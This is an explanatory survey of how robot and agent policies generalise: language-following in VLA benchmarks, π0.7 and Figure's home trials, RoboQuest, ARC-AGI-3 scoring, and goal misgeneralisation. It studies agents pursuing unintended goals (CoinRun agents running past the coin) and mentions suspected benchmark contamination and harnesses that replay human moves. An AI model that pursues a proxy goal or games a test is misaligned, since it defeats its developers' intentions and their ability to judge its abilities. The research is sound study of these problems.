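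In the last two rows, continued success at the original task is a bad sign. These scores are easy to misread because many benchmark tables list them next to scores for lighting or noise, where a high score is good.

OpenVLA-OFT failed this test in Fei and colleagues' experiments. Its success rate in the Object suite hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. When they asked for another item on the same table, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the robot almost never succeeded and usually went for the original item.

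Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that the same policy can follow a changed instruction in one suite of tasks and fail to in another. They kept the starting scene fixed, swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible there, and checked which task the robot completed. In LIBERO's Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In the Object suite, each task has its own arrangement of items, so the picture identifies it too. OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 97% of Goal episodes but in at most 1% of Object episodes.

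π0.5 also followed 97% of the swapped instructions in the Goal suite. In the Object suite it completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the original task in 30% and neither in 42%. It had not learned to ignore the instruction there, but it could not settle the conflict between what it read and what it saw.

Xie and Alanwar got this 97% with instructions that π0.5 had learned to carry out in that same scene. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues recombined familiar objects and actions into tasks π0.5 had never trained on, and it scored 0% on these new tasks in the same suite. So π0.5 can use an instruction to choose among the tasks it knows, but it struggles to put together a new one.

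*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training permits a policy to ignore language. Let H(x | y) be the uncertainty about x that remains once y is known, measured as entropy. Then

H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction) ≤ H(instruction | image).

The left side is the largest reduction in training loss possible from reading the instruction. If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, the right side is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the image already determines the instruction, the right side is 0, so reading the instruction can't reduce the training loss.

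The inequality shows only that a policy could ignore the instruction and still perform well. Xie and Alanwar tested whether a policy would do so by painting a coloured square in the corner of every training image in the Goal suite, with a different colour for each task. The image now identified the task, but the policy still followed 92% of swapped instructions, compared with 93% without the squares. It never learned to use the squares, probably because it could already tell the tasks apart from the instructions.

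One useful safeguard is to train a second policy without instructions and see how well it scores. In *LangForce* (2026), such a policy succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. When a policy can do this well without instructions, a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a policy follows them. This baseline serves the same purpose as random play in Procgen.

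A better test for language keeps the scene the same and varies only the request. In RoboTwin-Instr, built by Liang and colleagues, the starting images are identical down to the pixel. CogACT2 always pressed or lifted a stapler as asked, and it picked up the named object in 82.5% of attempts. But when it had to stack three coloured blocks in a stated order, it succeeded 10.8% of the time, and the best of the nine policies tested reached 14.2%. There are six possible orders, so a robot that always built the same stack without mistakes would be right about 17% of the time.

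Some policies do respond to language. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four policies on LIBERO and found that random sentences lowered the success of all four, and did so more than replacing a noun. The size of the effect varied between suites, so a single score for "language robustness" can be misleading.

### Newer scores on LIBERO-PRO

The best VLA policies now do well on LIBERO-Plus, but moved objects and new tasks remain difficult for them. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters by trial and error in LIBERO, without demonstrations. Before each movement, the model looks at the camera images, reasons in words and then states where the gripper should go next.

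| Policy | LIBERO | Restyled objects | Reworded | Moved objects | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, from Zhou and colleagues | 96.9% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| π0.5, from Liang and colleagues | 96.9% | 85.4% | 95.5% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| CogACT2 | 99.4% | 87.7% | 98.9% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Reasoning model | 74.4% | 60.2% | 73.3% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

The reasoning model performs worst of these policies on ordinary LIBERO but best when the movement has to change. It keeps about 77% of its baseline success on new tasks, while CogACT2 keeps about 34%. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because it reasons about the task rather than imitating demonstrations. The model does depend on reasoning, since its success on LIBERO fell to 21.9% when they made it reason less. But it also differs from the VLA policies in size and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.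 Its success on LIBERO-Plus also fell by 36.5 points when the arm started in a new position.

The scores in the two rows for π0.5 differ widely on new tasks, presumably because the rows reflect different versions of the test or of the fine-tuned policy. Scores from different papers therefore may not be comparable, even when the benchmark and the policy have the same names.

### Narrow fine-tuning and the limits of simulation

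Defenders of VLA policies can object that these benchmarks test a policy after fine-tuning on a small, uniform set of demonstrations, which may hide what it gained from broad training. There is good evidence for this from RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, which randomises the lighting, background, table height, instruction wording and distracting objects. Liang and colleagues list scores for policies fine-tuned on 50 uniform demonstrations per task, and for policies that also had 500 randomised ones.

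| Policy | Uniform data: normal test | Uniform data: randomised test | With randomised data: normal test | With randomised data: randomised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 77.8% | 1.9% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 47.9% | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| CogACT2 | 90.4% | 74.0% | 95.9% | 94.8% |

Fast-WAM, which had no earlier training on robot data, went from almost complete failure to 91.8%, so its collapse was due to its training data, not a limit of its design. The benefits of broad training also seem to partly remain after narrow fine-tuning, since π0.5 and CogACT2 did much better than Fast-WAM with the same uniform data, although they differ from it in other ways.

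The objection applies especially to Colosseum V2. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may have needed more demonstrations than they gave it, and its low baseline is consistent with this. Their figures apply only to one fine-tuned version of π0.5. However, many developers will fine-tune a policy in the same way, on a few hundred demonstrations from one room, and for them these results are a fair warning. Tests should use the version that will be deployed. For a policy trained on many homes, trials in real homes are a more direct test.

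Simulation may also mislead. To check this, Morgan and colleagues recreated five of their tasks with a real arm and tested an ACT policy under seven conditions, with 20 trials of each combination. Simulated success rates explained only about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). The best-fitting line was

simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1,

so a real success rate of 50% corresponds to about 58% in simulation. When they divided each score by the score without changes, simulated and real results differed by 12.3 points on average. Some of that difference must be chance, because 20 trials of a policy with a true success rate of 50% will typically miss it by about 9 points.

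The simulator is thus more useful for finding out which changes do the most harm than for predicting how often a real robot will succeed. But this conclusion is based on a single policy, which probably ignores its instructions, so the check provides little evidence about whether the results of simulated language tests hold for real robots. Colosseum V2 also simulates only rigid objects, so it can't test how a policy handles a towel or a bag of rice.

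## Trials in unfamiliar homes, tasks and games

Tests that change one thing at a time show what a policy is sensitive to, but a robot in an unfamiliar home faces a new room, new objects and perhaps a new task all at once. Trials under such conditions are closer to real use but harder to interpret, because a success shows little about generalisation unless we know how much of the situation was new.

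### A robot policy with detailed prompts

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence, the maker of π0.5, presented π0.7, a VLA policy with about 5 billion parameters. Earlier policies in the series received a short text description of the task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) added information about how to do the task. A prompt for peeling vegetables might contain the following:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
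|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables |
| Next step | pick up the peeler |
| Speed | 8,000 time steps for the whole task |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 |
| Mistakes | none |
| Type of command | joint positions |
| Subgoal images | the camera views as they should look shortly |

In training, these labels describe what happened in each recording. People rated the quality and marked the mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies top quality, no mistakes and a speed close to the faster recordings of the task. A separate world model generates the subgoal images and replaces them at least every four seconds.

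The labels let a policy learn from poor recordings. Suppose 40% of the recordings of shirt folding are sloppy. A policy trained without labels learns to imitate the mixture, so it will often fold sloppily too. A policy trained with labels learns to tell the two kinds apart, so it can be prompted to fold well. Ai and colleagues tested this by training on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their laundry recordings. As they added worse recordings, performance kept improving with labels but could decline without them.

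Removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks harmed performance on short unseen tasks much more than removing a random 20% did. This fits RLVE's finding that adding new kinds of problems helps more than adding examples of the old kinds.

The most impressive test used a pair of large industrial arms, the UR5e. The company had recorded laundry folding on smaller, lighter robots but never on this one. π0.7 still folded shirts with it successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who also knew the smaller robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. On a measure that gives credit for partial progress, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%. These were the operators' first attempts, so they would probably have improved with practice.

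The chore and the robot had each appeared in training, but never together. This is the same kind of novelty as Kirk and colleagues' example of low friction combined with low gravity. Overall, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

### Recombination or recall

A robot that seems to improvise may be repeating something from its very large training set, and the air fryer test shows how hard this is to rule out. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) reports that, after a long search, researchers found two episodes from a home in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related recordings of another type of robot in the public DROID dataset. None of them looked much like what the robot did in the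 test. Ai and colleagues add that similar appliances appeared in their videos of people.

An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence of novelty. Suppose a million episodes include 20 that show an air fryer under some other label. Someone who watched 1,000 of the million at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one of those 20. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may be present under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. They accept that the policy may mostly be "remixing" what it has learned, but argue that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation and that the practical consequences are much the same.

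Whether the policy recombines skills or recalls whole episodes matters to anyone who has to predict when the robot will succeed next, though not to someone who only wants a sweet potato cooked. If it recombines skills, it should manage many other pairings of familiar skills and objects, and fail when either the skill or the object is unfamiliar. A policy that recalls whole episodes should succeed only in situations close to those it has seen.

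The shirts are better evidence of recombination than the air fryer, partly because the company knew which robots it had used to record laundry and didn't have to rely on a search. Human operators of the smaller robot also often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped it vertically with the UR5e, which suits that robot's arms better. A policy that only replayed its recordings would not have made this change.

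Three checks can help in other cases:

- Compare the movements with the closest recordings, not just the names of the tasks.
- Remove the closest recordings, train again and repeat the trial. A large drop shows that the policy relied on them, although it may have relied on them for a part and not the whole.
- Plan the gaps in advance. With ten skills and ten types of object, for example, a developer could record 70 of the 100 pairings, chosen at random, and test on the other 30.

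The last option gives the clearest answer because nobody can choose the test cases after seeing what works. It is also the hardest to apply to a policy trained on web data, because nobody can search all of that data.

Another sign of recombination is that π0.7 could follow instructions that contradicted its training data, in which robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the opposite, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and its successor π0.6. It could also move food from the microwave to the fridge, although its training data contained only the reverse task, but this depended on the subgoal images. The world model that produces these images had learned from images and videos on the web, so part of the ability came from outside the robot policy.

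### What coaching contributes

When π0.7 was told only to load the sweet potato into the air fryer, it completed only part of the task, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues say that just stating a long, unfamiliar task doesn't work, because such tasks have several stages and can take up to five minutes.

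A coached success shows less than an uncoached one because the coach divides the task into steps and decides when to move on, so the robot only has to work out how to carry out each step. That is still difficult, since the robot must find the handle of an appliance it hardly knows, and earlier policies did very poorly with the same help. Any report that a robot "used an air fryer" should include who planned the steps.

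The company then used records of the coaching to train a higher-level policy that gives the instructions in the person's place. On five tasks, the robot did about as well by itself as with a live coach. This is no longer zero-shot, because the system has trained on the sequence of steps for each task. But the training required no new recordings of movements. People have to make those by steering a robot through the task, which is much harder than talking it through the steps a few times.

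### Thirty rented homes

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its model Helix 2.5, as its chief executive Adcock (2026) announced in September. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* describes the conditions:

- Figure collected no data in these homes and did not adjust the model to them.
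- An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for these chores.
- The robot had to finish the whole job, for example by putting away all 13 to 15 toys. There was no partial credit.
- If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure.

Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). This success rate is a stricter measure than the partial scores for π0.5's cleaning tasks, so the two can't be compared.

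If all 420 attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 61%. But attempts in one home share its furniture and lighting. If each home had 14 attempts and the robot's true success rates in different homes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would widen to about 48% to 65%.

Figure also tested how much Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour, contributes to Helix 2.5. Helix 2.5 trains first on Index and then on robot data for each chore. A model with the same design and robot data, but without Index, succeeded in 9% of attempts, so Index evidently made a large difference. The comparison doesn't show that recordings of people work better than other kinds of pretraining, because the model without Index started from random weights. Starting it from a pretrained vision-language model, as Figure did with its previous model, Helix 02, would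 have made a harder baseline to beat.

爱范儿 also reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much data for the chores, matched the success rate that Helix 02 had achieved in a single place where Figure had collected data. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to install robots without recording in each home. However, the comparison doesn't measure a generalisation gap, because the two results come from different models.

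Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), each chore had its own policy, built on the same base model. The trial therefore did not test whether the robot could tell from an instruction which chore to do.

None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, but even that share could be a lot of data. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings per second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's recordings would be more than 900 hours.

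极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say Figure AI's model does not generalise at all. That is hard to reconcile with a rise from 9% to 56% for new homes and objects, but the trial provides no evidence either way about new chores.

### Tasks that hide information

In an unfamiliar place, a robot may also lack information it needs, such as which drawer contains the scissors. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) presents ten such tasks for a simulated robot arm on a mobile base in a kitchen. In three, the robot must search for objects. In another three, it must inspect them, for example by turning cubes to count the painted faces. In the other four, it must run its own tests, such as placing a ball on a wobbly stand to find out which leg is short. The robot ends each attempt by pressing a button, so it also has to judge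 when it has finished.

The tests covered two very different kinds of agent. One was π0.5, fine-tuned separately for each task on 500 demonstrations. It outputs movements directly and has no memory of its previous actions.

The others were general multimodal models, which take text and images and were not trained on these demonstrations. At each turn, the model receives three camera images and the robot's position, writes out its reasoning, and gives one command, such as moving the gripper to stated coordinates or driving the base forward for a few seconds. The model keeps a written record of all its actions and reasoning in that attempt, but only the two most recent sets of images. It may give up to 200 commands.

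The table shows success rates for π0.5 and three of the six general models in the full evaluation, with 50 attempts at each task.

| Task | What is hidden | π0.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle box | order in which to slide the bolts | 2% | 90% | 96% | 68% |
| Painted cubes | marks on faces out of view | 0% | 36% | 30% | 14% |
| Locked storage | objects that unlock compartments | 0% | 28% | 28% | 6% |
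| Room search | location of several objects | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Search in the dark | location of several objects | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All ten tasks | | 0.2% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 13.8% |

π0.5 had learned its demonstrations well. On images from the training runs of the puzzle box, its predicted movements accounted for 96.5% of the variation in the recorded ones. Yet in complete rollouts it opened only one box in 50. Compounding errors could explain this, and so could memorisation of the training runs.

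The lack of memory must also have hurt π0.5's performance. If the robot pulls a bolt and it doesn't move, the scene looks the same as before, so nothing in the policy's input indicates that it should try a different bolt. The clothing classifier repeated its wrong guesses in a similar way. Liu and colleagues saw π0.5 repeat movements in loops or stop moving until time ran out. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5 also did not reliably open the boxes with uncovered bolts, whose order is visible from the start. The test kitchens also had styles and materials that the demonstrations lacked.

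The general models need no demonstrations, and they keep a written record that lets them recall details such as that a drawer was empty. But they are slow and expensive. An average attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $11 and took 54 minutes to cover about 10 minutes of simulated time. The simulation pauses while the model reasons, whereas a pan on a real stove would keep heating.

To find out why the general models fail, Liu and colleagues first tested the models' physical skills separately, giving them all the information that the full task would hide. Three of the models succeeded in 72% to 81% of these tests. Turning a cube always worked, but opening a drawer or cabinet worked only 30% to 60% of the time. The researchers then sorted the same three models' failures in the full tasks.

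| Cause | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | never opening the cabinet that holds the object | 38–41% |
| Wrong decision | seeing the object but not fetching it | 25–34% |
| Failed movement | dropping the object on the way | 19–23% |
| Side effect | spilling a mug's contents while reading its label | 7–13% |

Most failures came from how the models explored and what they concluded, rather than from poor control of the arm. When an object stayed hidden, its hiding place had typically appeared in the model's images at least five times. GPT-6 Astra almost always pressed the button to submit its work, but only 27% of its submissions were correct.

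A model that keeps a record doesn't always learn from it. When the puzzle box has a cover over its bolts, the robot has to discover their order by trying them. On boxes with the same number of bolts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94% of attempts without the cover and 96% with it, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94% to 37%. In about half of its failed attempts, Claude pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan. It repeated itself much like an agent with no memory, even though the conversation contained all its earlier tries.

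### Games with undisclosed rules

The RoboQuest instructions state the goal, but players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, receive neither the rules nor the goal. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, click on a cell, or both. The player must find out what these actions do and what counts as winning.

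*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the levels of ls20, one of the public games. The player moves with the arrow keys, and each level builds on what the player learned on earlier ones. On the first level, the exit door opens only if a key has the right shape, and the player can change the shape by using an object on the map. The second level adds items that restore the limited supply of moves. The third also requires the key to have the right colour. By the eighth, the player can see only part of the map.

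The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) wanted the games in *ARC-AGI-3* to share as little as possible with each other and with existing video games. Its practical test for similarity is to compare the length of one program that solves two games with the lengths of separate programs for each. If the separate programs have 100 lines each and a joint program of 100 lines or fewer solves both games, the games are probably too similar. This defines novelty more precisely than any of the robot trials did, although it seems hard to apply to kitchens.

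Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them solved it completely without having seen it before. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, though a given person may not solve them all.

### What a simple search can do

In 2025 the foundation released a preview with six games and 52 levels. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program for it that learns nothing in advance and has no idea what the games are about. It works like a person exploring a maze with a map and a pencil:

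1. Divide the picture into patches of a single colour, and ignore the part that looks like a status bar.
2. Treat each different picture as a place on the map, and record which action leads from one to another.
3. If the present picture offers a promising action that the program hasn't tried, try it. Patches that look like buttons come first.
4. Otherwise, go by the shortest known route to a picture with a promising untried action.
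5. If none is left anywhere, allow less promising actions too.

In runs of up to eight hours, the graph-search program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. The official test used only the three private games. The program came third, although an error in handling resets limited it to 12 levels. On the same games, random play solved 6 levels and a program built around the language model GPT-4.1 solved 5. The GPT-4.1 program scored low partly because it was slow and could make only about 4,000 moves per game, but the graph-search program solved 10 levels with the same number of moves.

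These results are out of date for language models, but they show that a count of solved levels can hide how the levels were solved. The graph search could use up to 96,000 moves per game, and it never worked out a rule. It depended on the same action always having the same result, and on the picture showing everything that mattered. It got stuck where there were too many possible pictures, as in ls20 from the third level on. A household robot could hardly use this method, because it can't reset the kitchen after each mistake.

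### Scoring by the number of actions

The full version of ARC-AGI-3 takes account of how many moves a player needs. For each level, let h be the number of moves taken by a typical person among those who completed it, and a the number taken by the agent. The score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human standard. If a person needs 10 moves and the agent needs 20, the agent gets 25%. If it needs 40, it gets about 6%. Internal reasoning doesn't count as a move. The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number, so an exhaustive search that takes thousands of moves would earn nothing.

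Later levels count for more. With five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. Suppose an agent matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%.

The total is the average over all games. The official figures for publicly available models come from 55 private games, which are deliberately different from the 25 public ones.

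| Model | Date | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | standard | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | standard | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | standard | 0.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | standard | 79% |

The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

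An agent that solved only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7%. The models of March 2026 scored below that. Eight months later, the best models had matched or come close to the human standard, so conclusions about language-model agents based on the March results are out of date.

An agent could score about 70% by finishing every level with about 19% more moves than people need. It could also score about 67% by matching people on most levels but often failing the last one. The score is therefore not the percentage of games solved, and a developer would need the results for each level to tell these cases apart.

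These scores may not always measure performance on something new, because a type of task that was new in March may be familiar to a model trained in the autumn. The private games make it hard to memorise solutions, but they do not stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

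### The software around the model

A language model by itself only turns input into output. Other software, called a harness, controls what input the model gets at each turn, what it can look up from earlier turns and which tools it can use. The foundation's standard harness is minimal. The prompt says that the model is playing a game and has to win, the model gets no tools, and each reply carries over to the next turn.

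Memory is the most obvious thing a harness can improve. A record of many 64 by 64 grids soon reaches the limit of how much text a model can take in, so a team at Duke University let the model write short programs to search its history. The company Symbolica instead used several copies of a model. The copy in charge never saw the game and received short written summaries from the others.

On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in the standard setup and 97.1% with the Duke harness, so the model could evidently read the pictures and choose good moves once it had suitable support. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers who built such harnesses for the foundation had worked with three public games and had not seen the rest, so a harness can also fail to generalise.

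GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 30 points from its adapted setup. The foundation keeps scores from harnesses made for the benchmark off its official leaderboard, because they partly measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote the harnesses. In the extreme case, a harness that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public games. Excluding such scores is the right policy for comparing models on unfamiliar tasks. Someone about to deploy an agent should instead test the model together with the software that will run it, on tasks that the software's developers have not seen.

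## Finding out which goal the agent carries into new situations

An agent that fails in a new situation may lack the skill it needs, or it may have the skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal. A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and in it the agent's actions are feasible and effective but not what its designers intended. More practice at the same tasks won't necessarily fix this, and may only make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

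### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random reachable place.

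The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

An agent that always runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their trained agents missed the real coin less often than that, so the coin must have had some influence on where they went.

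They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past it in the test, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. The layout had always varied between levels, which taught the agents to handle new obstacles, but only varying the coin's position could teach them that the coin was the goal.

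Both "go right" and another wrong goal, "reach the tall wall beside the coin", fit this behaviour. Further experiments supported "go right" as the explanation of the agents' actions. However, the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned to value a location instead of a direction. A tester who looked only at the critic's estimates could therefore misjudge which goal the agent's actions serve.

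### Why reward cannot separate goals that coincide

Let R be the reward for reaching the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. If the two agree in every training episode, then every policy π has the same average return under both:

J_R(π) = J_R′(π).

As in the corridors with the coloured signs, the training data are the same for either goal, so they don't determine which one the agent learns. That depends on which goal the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect a wrong goal to have an advantage when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or brings reward more often.

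Even a few levels with a moved coin break the tie. Suppose an agent that runs right hits a moved coin by accident 30% of the time and otherwise plays perfectly. If 2% of the training levels have a moved coin, its average return is

10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.3) = 9.86,

compared with 10 for an agent that goes for the coin. A developer could easily overlook this difference, but it gives the training method a reason to prefer the coin.

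Training an agent in situations where two possible goals call for different actions does not always teach it the intended goal. In one maze experiment, the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, but the agents kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large.

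An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a useful step towards the reward in training. In another game, the agent collected keys and received a reward for each chest it opened with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

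Sometimes the developer hasn't decided which goal is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake if the developer wanted it to find lines, but not if they wanted it to find yellow things.

### Goals left over from earlier training

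Many agents are trained in several stages with different goals, and they may still pursue an early goal after the later stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that see a picture of a small maze. The agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, each on a different red or black object, which produced another 96 agents, for a total of 108. In the tests, each maze contained two objects, drawn from 24 that included a new colour and two new shapes. They ran every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

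Nothing in training told the agents how to choose between two objects, so they could have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

Suppose one agent's scores are 2 for a red cross, 0.5 for a red ring and 0 for a black diamond. It should then choose the cross over the ring 82% of the time, the ring over the diamond 62% of the time, and the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. If the agent chose the diamond over the cross, no set of scores could fit all three choices well.

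They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Guessing would be right half the time, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even in situations they weren't trained on.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence of all the features, and black had the weakest. But colour mattered more than shape to the agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so a tester has to measure which features matter to a particular agent rather than rely on a general rule.

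Preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, but it valued the new goal's other feature less than it would have otherwise. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring could therefore end up with different preferences from one trained in the opposite order.

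### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others.
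2. Give the simulated agent ten adjustable numbers w, and calculate the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. The matrix S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.
3. Convert the value into the probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ) that the agent reaches the object rather than nothing.
4. Simulate a training stage by adjusting w in small steps to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy of p. The entropy is largest at p = 0.5, so this term keeps the agent from becoming completely reliable.
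5. Start the next stage with the numbers from the end of the previous one.
6. Choose S, τ and the starting value of w so that the predictions fit the measured preferences of a set of real agents. Then predict the preferences of others.

If a stage continues for long enough, the value of its goal approaches 1/τ. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the result is

w_new = w_old + (1/τ − v_old) · Sᵀφ / |Sᵀφ|²,

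where v_old is the goal's value before the stage begins. The formula makes the smallest change to w that raises the goal to the required value. It leaves everything else alone, which is why old preferences survive.

As an invented example, suppose that 1/τ = 5, all values start at 0, S is 1 for colours and 2 for shapes, and features don't affect each other. Under the formula, shape then gets four times as much of any new value as colour does.

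| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Red ring | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

In the last row, the red ring is worth 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, as the second stage requires. Because red already had some value, the ring shape gained only 3.2 instead of 4. The red cross is now worth 5.8. When both objects are present and the agent reaches one, it should choose the cross 69% of the time, even though it was trained most recently on the ring. A test with only a red ring wouldn't reveal this preference, because the agent would reach the ring more than 99% of the time.

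Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The method predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried, including one that used only the last stage of training. When they fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted well for agents with two. An alternative that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order probably matters less than which goals the agent trained on.

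The method isn't yet practical for most developers. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages and a single random seed for each agent. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. They drew the objects themselves, so they could list the features that might matter, but nobody has such a list for a kitchen. Fitting S also requires many trained agents, while a robot developer may have only one. Still, the results are a good reason to include the goals of earlier training stages when testing which goal an agent has learned.

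### Failures outside the tested types of task

A language model may be capable of several different behaviours, and further training may only change which of them it shows. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which this happens on purpose. They treat the model as a mixture,

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …,

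where x is the prompt, y is the reply, each πᵢ is a complete way of behaving and wᵢ is the probability that the model uses it.

In their simplest experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used 1,500 example replies to train a small model to imitate two such policies, called Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question with the label A or B in front, and the same questions appeared with both labels. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The trained model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

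Next, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A raised accuracy on these questions from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to 0%, because the model now almost always replied as Alice. Training only on questions labelled B had the opposite effect. The model could still answer the same questions under the label it was trained on, so it hadn't lost the knowledge it needed.

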